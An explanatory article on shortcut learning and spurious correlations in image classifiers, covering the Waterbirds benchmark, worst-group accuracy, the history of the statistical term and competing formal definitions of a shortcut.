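# Shortcut learning, spurious correlations and Clever Hans behaviour: what the terms mean and how they relate

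## Background: how a model can be right for the wrong reason

Machine-learning models sometimes reach the right answer by using a cue their makers did not intend, and they go wrong when that cue changes or disappears. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that label cows well on grassland but fail on a cow at a beach, because they had learned to use grass to predict "cow".

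In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang (2024) recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that heatmaps of the parts of each image that drove the output highlighted a metal token, which technicians lay in the corner of the picture. Different hospitals place the token slightly differently, so it indicates which hospital took the X-ray. Some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, so the network could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone, with little use of the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

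"Shortcut learning" is one of several names for this. Starting with how models are ordinarily trained and tested makes it easier to see what these names have in common.

### Training and testing a model

In supervised learning, a developer starts with examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of functions for one that turns the inputs into the labels. The developer doesn't specify how the function should do this, and for most interesting tasks couldn't. For example, no one can write down which patterns of pixels make a picture show a cow, so the developer supplies examples instead.

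A *feature* is any property of an input that a model could use, from the value of one pixel to "water in the background". A *core feature* is one that the developer means the model to use, such as the shape of the animal. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the training data but is not a core feature.

The usual training criterion is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It needs a loss function ℓ, which gives a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. From n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, ERM picks the function f with the smallest average loss:

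(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula has no term that specifies which features f should use. If two functions have the same average loss, ERM rates them as equally good, even if one uses the cow and the other uses the grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the training task consists only of images and labels. It includes no information about what defines each class, so it does not rule out the unintended solution.

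A function could also fit the training examples by memorising them, which would be useless on new ones. To guard against that, developers split their data at random and keep one part, the test set, out of training. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution; statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A good score on it is evidence of good average performance on further data from the same source, but not on data from other sources.

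### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to measure this weakness, and it has since become a standard benchmark. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature whose strength is known exactly, which would not be the case in ordinary photographs.

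A *group* is the set of all examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The original paper gives the training total and the size of the smallest group, and Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list all the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Result of the rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
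| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | all right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | all right |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

A rule could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background. On the training data, it would be right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. All 240 errors would fall in the two small groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, where its accuracy would be 0%. On the test set, it would be right for only 2,897 of 5,794 images, or 50%, which is no better than guessing, because each kind of bird is divided evenly between the two backgrounds.

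Suppose the only alternative to the background rule were a rule that uses the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time in every group. Most people would prefer the shape rule, but ERM with a loss that counts errors would choose the background rule, because it is right 95% of the time. ERM would choose a shape rule that was right 100% of the time, but only because of those 240 images. Without them, the two rules would be equally accurate on the training set.

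*Worst-group accuracy* is the measure that separates them. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy of f = the minimum, over all groups g, of the accuracy of f on g

The background rule gets 0% and the imperfect shape rule gets 90%.

Trained networks fall somewhere between the two. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues took ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds with ERM. After one pass through the data, its average test accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the pure background rule would give. After 300 passes, the average was 97.3% and the worst group was 60.0%. By then the network must have used the bird to some extent, because a network using only the background could not average above 95%. The two measures moved together only loosely, with the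 average rising by 3.5 percentage points and the worst group by more than 53.

Later ERM runs with the same architecture have mostly reached higher worst-group accuracy, though the results vary considerably. Chakraborty and colleagues report 76.8%. The baseline in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reached 70.8%, with an average of 91.6%, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, obtained 74.9%, with 93.6% overall. Roder and Schweighofer also trained without the two minority groups, and worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and overall accuracy to 68.4%. The overall figure is still higher than the 50% of the background rule, so the network had learned something about birds even though the background alone was enough to classify every training image.

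Better pretraining helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted a plain linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% with the smallest model (21 million parameters) to 92.8% with the largest (1.1 billion). Waterbirds is therefore nearly solved for the largest pretrained models, but the same large model scored only 52.4% on the harder of two settings of Spawrious, a benchmark of generated images with misleading backgrounds.

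A model can do badly on one of the groups in Waterbirds even if it has not trained on the dataset. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, without this training and told it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group. The low score alone does not show that the background caused the errors, because a group can be hard for other reasons.

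### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set on purpose. Had they split the data at random, as developers normally do, the test set would have had the same 95-to-5 proportions as the training set, and the background rule would have scored about 95% on it. Average accuracy is a weighted sum of the group accuracies, and with the training proportions the weights are:

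average = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water)

A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, and few people would investigate a loss of that size. Even a developer who checked the group separately would have few images to work with, because a random test set of 1,000 images would contain about 12 waterbirds on land. This was one reason for balancing the test set. The averages in the original paper, such as the 97.3% above, are weighted by each group's share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy on a test set with the same proportions.

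Training accuracy is no more informative. The network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst test group had 100% on every group in training. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models large enough to fit every training image. The smallest groups had the highest test error despite zero training error, which suggests that the models had in effect memorised the few exceptions and relied on the background for the rest.

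A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The Waterbirds test set has one by construction, according to the dataset's card on Hugging Face. The shift is simple because images within each group come from the same process in both sets, and only the groups' shares change, from roughly 73, 4, 1 and 22% in training to 39, 39, 11 and 11% in the test set. Under such a shift, a model's average accuracy is still a weighted average of the same four group accuracies, with new weights, so it can never fall below the lowest of the four. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a floor for every possible mix of the groups, which makes it useful when nobody knows what mix the model will be used on.

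The guarantee holds only if someone has thought of the spurious feature and recorded its value for each test image. A hospital that had never considered the metal tokens would have no groups to compare. The guarantee also doesn't cover a shift that alters the images within a group, such as a new type of camera.

Geirhos and colleagues give an even plainer example, in which an ordinary test cannot show which rule the model learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An i.i.d. test set has the same regularities, so all three rules pass it. The network had learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance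 when the researchers moved the shapes to other places. Tests on data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution tests.

Small details of training can change which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models did equally well on held-out data from the same source but differed, sometimes widely, on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many such models. Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds results are consistent with this on a small scale. Over five runs, their ERM figure for the worst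 group had a spread of 3.3 points, compared with 0.4 for overall accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a worse situation, in which the unintended cue carries information that the core features lack. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. In that case, the best possible score on an i.i.d. test requires using the ink, and picking the model with the highest score means picking one that depends on it. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so a model can score well on an ordinary test with either rule. Both situations call for additional tests. Waterbirds provides two of the kinds that D'Amour and colleagues describe, which measure accuracy on each subgroup and accuracy on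 data with a deliberately changed distribution.

### One problem, many names

Several research communities ran into this problem separately and named it differently. Machine-learning papers use the terms *shortcuts*, *spurious correlations*, *dataset bias*, *confounders* and *Clever Hans behaviour*. Others treat it as a question of *group robustness*, *covariate shift*, *anti-causal learning* or *simplicity bias*. Security researchers study *backdoors*, which work in a closely related way. Geirhos and colleagues find counterparts in comparative psychology (*unintended cue learning*) and education (*surface learning*).

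According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, groups that use different terms have developed their methods independently, and newcomers struggle to see which results are relevant to each other. The survey treats "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounders" as names for the same fundamental issue. It also acknowledges that authors often use these terms informally, and that "confounder" has an older meaning in causal analysis that much of the machine-learning literature does not follow.

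## Spurious correlation: the statistical meaning and the machine-learning meaning

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for a correlation that a calculation creates between unrelated numbers. By the 1950s it had come to mean a correlation without a causal link, which is still the usual sense in statistics. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it for a correlation that they do not want a model to rely on. In some important cases, a correlation is spurious in only one of these last two senses.

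### From Pearson's ratios to common causes

Biologists often divide one body measurement by another to allow for differences in size. Pearson showed that the division can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that three lengths x, y and z vary independently. The ratios x/z and y/z will still be correlated, because a specimen with an unusually large z tends to have a low value of both. If the lengths vary only modestly around their averages, the correlation between the two ratios is approximately

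v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of x, y and z, each divided by its mean. When all three are equal, the formula gives one half. A simulation of 500 triples, with each standard deviation at 10% of the mean, gave 0.53. The statistician G. Udny Yule used bones as an illustration in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If someone measured three bones of the human skeleton and grouped the measurements in threes at random, the ratios of two of them to the third would probably still have a correlation approaching 0.5. Pearson's worry was that biologists would take such a figure for an "organic" correlation, one that reflects a real relationship between parts of the body.

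Pearson also applied the word to mixtures. In a passage quoted on a lecture slide, he concluded that a mixture of different groups will show some correlation even if none of the groups shows any on its own.

The data for Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray network contained a correlation of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and that 300 of A's and 20 of B's come from patients with pneumonia. Each hospital always puts the metal token in its own fixed position, so within either hospital the token's position gives no information about who is ill. In the pooled data, 30% of the scans with A's token position come from pneumonia patients, compared with 2% of those with B's, and the correlation between token position and disease is 0.38.

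Unrelated quantities can also correlate because both drift over time. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, called these "nonsense-correlations". Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the next century.

In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon gave the term an explicitly causal definition. He considered what happens to the correlation between two variables, x and y, when a third variable, z, enters the analysis. In the linear case, if z is a common cause and the only source of the correlation, then

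r(x, y) = r(x, z) × r(y, z)

where r is the correlation coefficient, and the correlation between x and y disappears once the analysis holds z fixed. Unfortunately, the same equation holds if x affects z and z affects y, in which case x really is a cause of y. The numbers alone cannot separate the two situations, so Simon first had to define a causal order among the variables. Pearson's ratios fit this scheme as well, since z affects both x/z and y/z.

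In current statistical usage, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or through a third variable. A popular test for causation is whether changing one variable would change the other. Bell and Wang illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so these two are correlated, but altering the tide would not alter the light. The correlation is therefore spurious. It is also stable, and a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night. (The relationship is not a straight line. Tides are largest at both full moon and new moon, so the brightest and the darkest nights both go with large tides.)

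Bell and Wang contrast this with a correlation between the moon's phase and air quality that results from sampling error and disappears in a new sample. The statistical term covers both cases, though only the second would mislead a forecaster in ordinary use. But a forecast based on brightness would fail if someone put floodlights on the beach, because they would change the brightness without changing the moon's position.

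### The machine-learning usage

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is usually an association between the label and a spurious feature. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, gives a typical description, in which "non-essential features" vary with the labels by coincidence. In many of the standard examples, however, the correlation is not a coincidence. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so a photographer photographing birds at random would also find a correlation between the type of bird and the background.

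The two meanings often agree, but neither contains the other:

| Cue and target | Statistical meaning | Usual machine-learning meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Metal token and pneumonia | Spurious, because the hospital accounts for the correlation | Spurious |
| Brightness of the night and tidal range | Spurious, because the moon causes both | Not spurious, if the aim is to forecast tides |
| Surgical ink and skin cancer | Not spurious, because the lesion leads the doctor to add the ink | Spurious |
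| Cloudy patches in the lungs and pneumonia | Not spurious, because the disease produces them | Not spurious |

The third row is the skin-lesion network that D'Amour and colleagues discuss. The ink is an effect of the lesion's appearance, so a causal path runs from the disease to the mark. Few people would want a diagnostic tool to depend on the mark, though, because the tool would be of little use for a patient no doctor had yet examined.

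### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang reviewed machine-learning papers to find out what researchers mean by "spurious", if not "non-causal". They searched the database Semantic Scholar for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and found 713 with at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 at random, of which 49 were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Each of them independently read and coded these 65 papers, and they then agreed on a list of reasons that authors gave for objecting to a correlation. With an assistant, they applied the list to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the final sample to 287.

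They call the reasons *pragmatic frames*, since each concerns what a correlation does in practice:

| Frame | Correlations a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those that are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those that a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
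| Causal definition | Those that are causal | 12 | 4% |

The counts add up to 375 because a paper could fall under several headings. They record what authors appealed to, often as motivation in an introduction rather than as a formal definition. The search may also have undercounted causal definitions, because researchers working on causal methods can write about "invariance" or "confounding" without using any of the three search phrases. Even if the true share were several times higher, causal definitions would still be in the minority.

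Bell and Wang use the X-ray network to introduce the four frames, and they have an objection to each one.

On the relevance frame, the token is spurious because it has nothing to do with the lungs. Bell and Wang object that authors leave "relevant" undefined, and that the list of available labels often determines what counts as relevant. They give the example of a photograph of an angler holding a tench from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The possible labels include "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer would probably consider the angler relevant too. The X-ray task can also be interpreted in more than one way. The hospital is irrelevant if the network is meant to find signs of disease in the lungs, but if it is meant to estimate how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, the local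 rate of the disease is useful evidence that a good doctor would take into account.

Whether a correlation generalises depends on which new data one has in mind, although this criterion seems more objective because anyone can measure accuracy on new data. The token fails here because the network did badly on scans from new hospitals, but a random test set from the hospitals that supplied the training scans would not have revealed a problem. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which data they mean. Every correlation fails in some conceivable dataset, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious. Phrases like "natural distribution shifts" don't help much, because they leave open whether the new images should come from another city or another continent.

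A radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a piece of metal, so the network also fails on human-likeness. This frame is common in work on vision. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, criticised networks for recognising objects by texture, since people rely on shape. Bell and Wang reply that nobody has a complete account of how people see. Most psychological research has used participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. They also question whether human-likeness is the right aim, because developers of medical systems often want to do better than doctors, and a system limited to the cues that doctors use might not be able to.

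The harm in the X-ray case is a wrong diagnosis. With the invented numbers above, a network that relied only on the token would rank all 20 pneumonia patients at hospital B as less likely to have the disease than the 700 patients at hospital A who did not have it. Bell and Wang object that the harmfulness frame requires someone to decide which harms count, and whether a model should represent the world as it is or as it could be. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that always draws nurses as women reproduces a stable fact and also reinforces a stereotype.

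Bell and Wang say that researchers sometimes object to a correlation just because it involves a sensitive attribute. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women. Researchers treat gender as a spurious feature for predicting hair colour, though Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm as a stereotype.

### Cases where the frames disagree

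The metal token counts as spurious under all four frames, so it makes a good teaching example but a poor test of the definitions. Cases that count as spurious under one frame but not another are more informative.

Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a pattern in the lung tissue that is too fine for any radiologist to see but accompanies the disease at every hospital in the world. The cue is stable and obviously connected to the task, but no human would use it. A developer who followed the human-likeness frame would train the network to ignore the pattern, which would make its diagnoses less accurate at every hospital. Human-likeness might still be useful as a warning sign, since a cue that no expert recognises deserves extra checks before anyone trusts it.

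The opposite disagreement occurs with birds. Experienced birdwatchers use habitat to identify a distant bird, so a model that partly used the water behind the bird would be doing the same. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the background still counts as spurious because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics.

Bell and Wang's discussion of online abuse gives an example of a correlation that can generalise and still be harmful. Some minority groups receive a lot of abuse, so mentions of these groups are correlated with toxic posts, and the correlation is likely to persist in new data. A filter that relies on it will also flag innocent posts in which people mention their own identity. Its average accuracy could rise while its accuracy on these posts fell. Someone testing the filter on new data from the same website would miss this problem unless they examined the innocent mentions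 separately.

These disagreements affect what a developer should do next. Data from more hospitals would help with a cue that fails to generalise, but data from more websites would not remove a correlation found on all of them.

### Does a spurious correlation have to be imperfect?

In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal definition. Each training example has a label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of y. A spurious correlation, written ⟨y, a⟩, is an association between the two in which the same attribute value occurs with more than one label in the training set. Waterbirds meets this condition because water appears behind 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. A model that uses a to predict y will then be wrong about examples with the same attribute value but a different label.

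"Non-predictive" is an awkward word here, because the attribute does help predict the label in the training data, where 85% of the images with water show waterbirds. Ye and colleagues themselves explain that ordinary training will favour an attribute that is strongly correlated with the label and fairly easy to learn. They probably mean that the attribute does not determine the label, or that its predictive value will not last. The later journal version, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the second reading. It explains that these features and correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift, which is the generalisability frame.

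*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that the 2024 definition excludes some spurious correlations, because a correlation of exactly one can also be spurious. Suppose that every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The signature occurs with only one label, so it fails the definition's condition that the same value must occur with several. The correlation is still spurious, because a model could use the signature to tell the pictures apart without learning anything about birds.

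This objection seems right, and an experiment by Roder and Schweighofer shows its practical importance. When they removed the two minority groups from Waterbirds, the background became a perfect predictor of the label in the training data, and worst-group accuracy fell by more than half. A definition that requires exceptions in the training set would no longer count the background as spurious, even though relying on it did more damage than before.

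*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the requirement reflects the perspective of research on group robustness. Methods that give extra weight to the minority groups need at least a few examples from each, and a perfect correlation leaves those groups empty. So the 2024 definition describes fairly well the cases these methods can address, but it is too narrow as a general account.

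*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines spurious correlations relative to the task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious, however strong it is. The survey divides these correlations by origin. *World-induced* correlations exist in the world itself, like the one between waterbirds and water. *Sampling-induced* correlations come from how someone collected the data, like the signatures. This definition easily handles the perfect correlation, but it depends heavily on the word "relevant", which Bell and Wang complain that authors leave undefined.

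### Is spuriousness in the data or in the developer's intent?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wants, so it seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". The strongest support for this is a variation on Waterbirds in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature, and the correlation between the bird's features and the target would be spurious. The images and their correlations would be the same, so the data alone cannot determine which correlation is spurious.

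The best reply is that some kinds of irrelevance do not depend on what the developer wants or thinks. For example, moving a metal token does not give a patient pneumonia, and curing the patient does not move the token. In some artificial tasks, one can even prove that a feature plays no part in determining the label.

Many researchers do describe their goal in causal terms. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, see a field that is divided by terminology but shares the goal of making models rely on causally relevant features. The small number of causal definitions in Bell and Wang's sample may therefore reflect the difficulty of establishing causation, and does not show that researchers consider it unimportant. A training set is a fixed record, so nobody can move the tokens to see what happens. Bell and Wang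 cite some researchers who think that algorithms could in principle extract causal structure from such data, and others who call the task hopeless.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because whether a cue is acceptable depends not only on the causal facts but also on what the model is for and where people will use it. A forecaster may use night-time brightness to predict the tides even though it does not cause them, whereas a diagnostic tool should ignore the ink on a skin lesion, which is there because of the lesion.

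Whether a cue is spurious depends on the model's purpose, just as whether a dose of medicine is too high depends on the patient, but neither is a matter of opinion. "In the eye of the beholder" therefore goes too far. Intent determines the task and the range of conditions in which the model should work. After that, whether a cue is suitable is largely a factual question, and the developer can get the answer wrong. For example, a developer who wants to detect pneumonia at any hospital, and who believes that the position of the token will help, is mistaken by their own standard.

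On this view, a claim that a correlation is spurious is incomplete unless it specifies the target and the intended conditions of use. For the X-ray network, others can test the claim that a correlation is "spurious for detecting pneumonia at hospitals that supplied no training scans". People may still disagree about the model's purpose, since a hospital, its patients and a software company can want different things from it. Bell and Wang cite a 2022 proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should each help define the tests a model must pass.

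## Shortcut: four formal definitions and the cases that test them

A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious feature, whereas a spurious correlation is in the data whether or not any model uses it. This definition of a shortcut is good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't specify how to tell which features are spurious or what counts as relying on one. Of the more exact definitions that researchers have tried to give, four are worth comparing in detail, partly because they give different results for Waterbirds, the field's standard example.

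### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

Geirhos and colleagues start from decision rules, meaning any way of assigning a category to every possible input, and narrow them down in stages:

1. *All possible rules.* Most of these are useless. In the task of telling stars from moons, one of them answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which fails because moons have white pixels too.
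2. *Rules that work on the training data.* Some of these work nowhere else, because they overfit.
3. *Rules that also work on an i.i.d. test set*, which comes from the same source as the training data.
4. *Rules that also work on out-of-distribution data.* The intended solution is one of these.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and the i.i.d. test set but fails on out-of-distribution data. Anyone with both kinds of test data can apply this definition without looking inside the model.

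Choosing the test data is difficult. Moving the stars and moons to other corners exposes a network that learned location, but a rule that counts white pixels would pass that test and fail only when the sizes vary. The intended solution, a rule based on shape, can also fail a shifted test, for example if the pictures are so blurred that a star looks like a moon. That failure doesn't make it a shortcut, so the definition needs tests that the intended solution passes. Geirhos and colleagues list a well-defined intended solution among the conditions for a good out-of-distribution test, and give training on photographs and testing on white noise as an example that lacks one.

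The scheme also treats "working" as all or nothing, which makes it hard to place the Waterbirds network that averaged 97.3% accuracy but got 60.0% on its worst group. The network did much better on that group than the background rule, which got 0%, but its accuracy there was still well below what anyone would want.

### Stipulating which features are relevant

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut through the features that a model uses. The survey's definition has four ingredients:

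- a set F of features, from raw pixels to attributes such as the colour of a bird's wing;
- a task T, which maps some of these (F_input) to others (F_target), with no feature in both sets;
- a subset F_relevant of the input features, containing those that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way;
- a function c, which gives each pair of features a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when they are more strongly correlated in the dataset.

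A correlation c(fᵢ, fⱼ) is spurious if fⱼ is a target feature and fᵢ is an input feature outside F_relevant. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey does not derive F_relevant, so someone who knows the task has to supply it.

The survey also formally distinguishes world-induced from sampling-induced correlations. It assumes a ground-truth distribution of observations, P_gt, which nobody can sample directly, and a distorted version of it, P, from which datasets are drawn. A correlation is *world-induced* if it is present in P_gt and *sampling-induced* if it results from the difference between P_gt and P. Selection bias is the general cause of sampling-induced correlations. For example, a collector may photograph some combinations of features too often or take measurements with a systematic error.

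Most sampling-induced correlations are *accidental*, such as those that come from careless scraping of the web. Others are *deliberate*. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. More harmlessly, developers plant them as watermarks to identify a model as their own, and researchers build them into datasets for testing robustness.

These categories can be hard to apply. The link between waterbirds and water is world-induced for real birds, but Sagawa and colleagues deliberately created it in the Waterbirds dataset. The correlation between the metal token and pneumonia is world-induced if P_gt describes scans from the same hospitals, because any representative pool of those scans would contain it, but not if P_gt describes chest X-rays in general.

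The distinction is still useful in practice because more representative sampling would remove a sampling-induced correlation but would reproduce a world-induced one in both the training and test sets.

### Information that disappears in deployment

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the spurious feature by what it adds to the core feature. They split the input into two parts and compare the distribution during training with the distribution in deployment, when people actually use the model. Let P(y | a) be the probability of the target y given a. The two parts are the core feature and the spurious feature if

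in training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

in deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means that a predictor relies on the spurious feature.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example that fits this definition well. In one dataset of chest X-rays, many patients with pneumothorax (air collected around the lung) already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. Where the air is hard to see, the drain gives a network information that the lung does not. The patients the network is meant to diagnose have not been treated yet, so none has a drain, and its absence gives no information about who is ill.

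Tanaka and colleagues study a different problem, predicting how well optimisation algorithms will find the lowest value of a function. Some of these algorithms only compare values, so stretching the scale without changing the order of the values doesn't affect their search. For two such algorithms, a model using 59 numerical summaries of each function had an R² of 0.85, which means that its predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. A model using only the 36 summaries that stretching doesn't change reached 0.45. Part of the first model's advantage disappeared when the researchers stretched the test functions, so that part came from information the algorithms ignore. They also note that a single summary can mix information the algorithms use with information they ignore, so real inputs may not divide neatly into a core part and a spurious part.

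This definition has the advantage that nobody has to declare a feature relevant. Given a proposed split and enough data from both distributions, one could test the two conditions. But someone still has to decide what the deployment distribution is. A harmful correlation that persists in deployment, such as the one between mentions of minority groups and online abuse, would not count as spurious if it still added information there.

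### Comparing two features where they conflict

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) makes the model's behaviour part of the definition. For a task with two classes, the paper defines a feature as a function of the input that takes exactly two values, such as "land" and "water" for the background. A core feature has the same value for any two examples if and only if they have the same label.

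A shortcut is then a relation between two features, α and β, for a given model f. It depends on pairs of examples on which the features conflict:

- Ω_α contains the pairs that differ in α and agree in β;
- Ω_β contains the pairs that agree in α and differ in β.

For each set, Li and colleagues calculate

S(f) = the average, over the pairs in the set, of [same output] − [same label]

where each bracket is 1 if the two examples have the same output (or label) and 0 if they do not. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S_α < S_β, and the *shortcut bias* is (S_β − S_α)/2.

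Waterbirds shows how the calculation works. Let α be the background and β the type of bird, and take one model that follows only the background and another that follows only the bird:

| Pairs | Same label | Background model: same output | Background model: S | Bird model: same output | Bird model: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω_α: same type of bird, different backgrounds | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
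| Ω_β: different types of bird, same background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model that follows the background has a shortcut bias of (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. The model that follows the bird has a bias of (0 − 0)/2 = 0.

When β is a core feature, as here, the shortcut bias is the average of two error rates. One is how often the output differs between two birds of the same type on different backgrounds. The other is how often it is the same for two birds of different types on the same background.

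### Four cases on which the definitions differ

None of the four papers applies its definition to all of the cases below. Unless a source is named, the results come from applying the definitions directly. The table assumes that the model relies on the cue in question.

| Case | Geirhos and colleagues | *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | Tanaka and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
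|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core feature fully determines the label | Shortcut | Shortcut | Not a shortcut | Shortcut |
| The cue matches the label in every training example | Shortcut, but only shifted data can reveal it | Shortcut | Depends on whether the core feature determines the label | Undefined on the training data |
| Two cues predict the label only in combination | Shortcut | Shortcut only if F includes the combination | Depends on whether the core feature determines the label | Measured properly only if α is the combination |
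| The task changes from bird type to habitat | Using the bird becomes the shortcut | Using the bird becomes the shortcut | Neither rule is a shortcut | Using the bird becomes the shortcut |

### A core feature that fully determines the label

A gull is a waterbird whether the picture shows it on a lake or in a bamboo forest, so once the type of bird is known, the background adds no information about the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call a feature like the type of bird a *perfect stable feature* and note that many common tasks in the field have one. Hair colour in CelebA is another example. According to *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), most datasets labelled by people have such a feature. A rare exception is a set of pictures in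 which the object is blurred, so the labellers may rely on the background.

This is a serious problem for the definition in Tanaka and colleagues' paper. Even in training, the background adds no information about the label beyond what the bird provides, so it fails the first condition and is not spurious. Under this definition, a network that used only the water would not be taking a shortcut. The definition excludes the field's standard benchmark and, if the 2021 paper is right, most labelled datasets.

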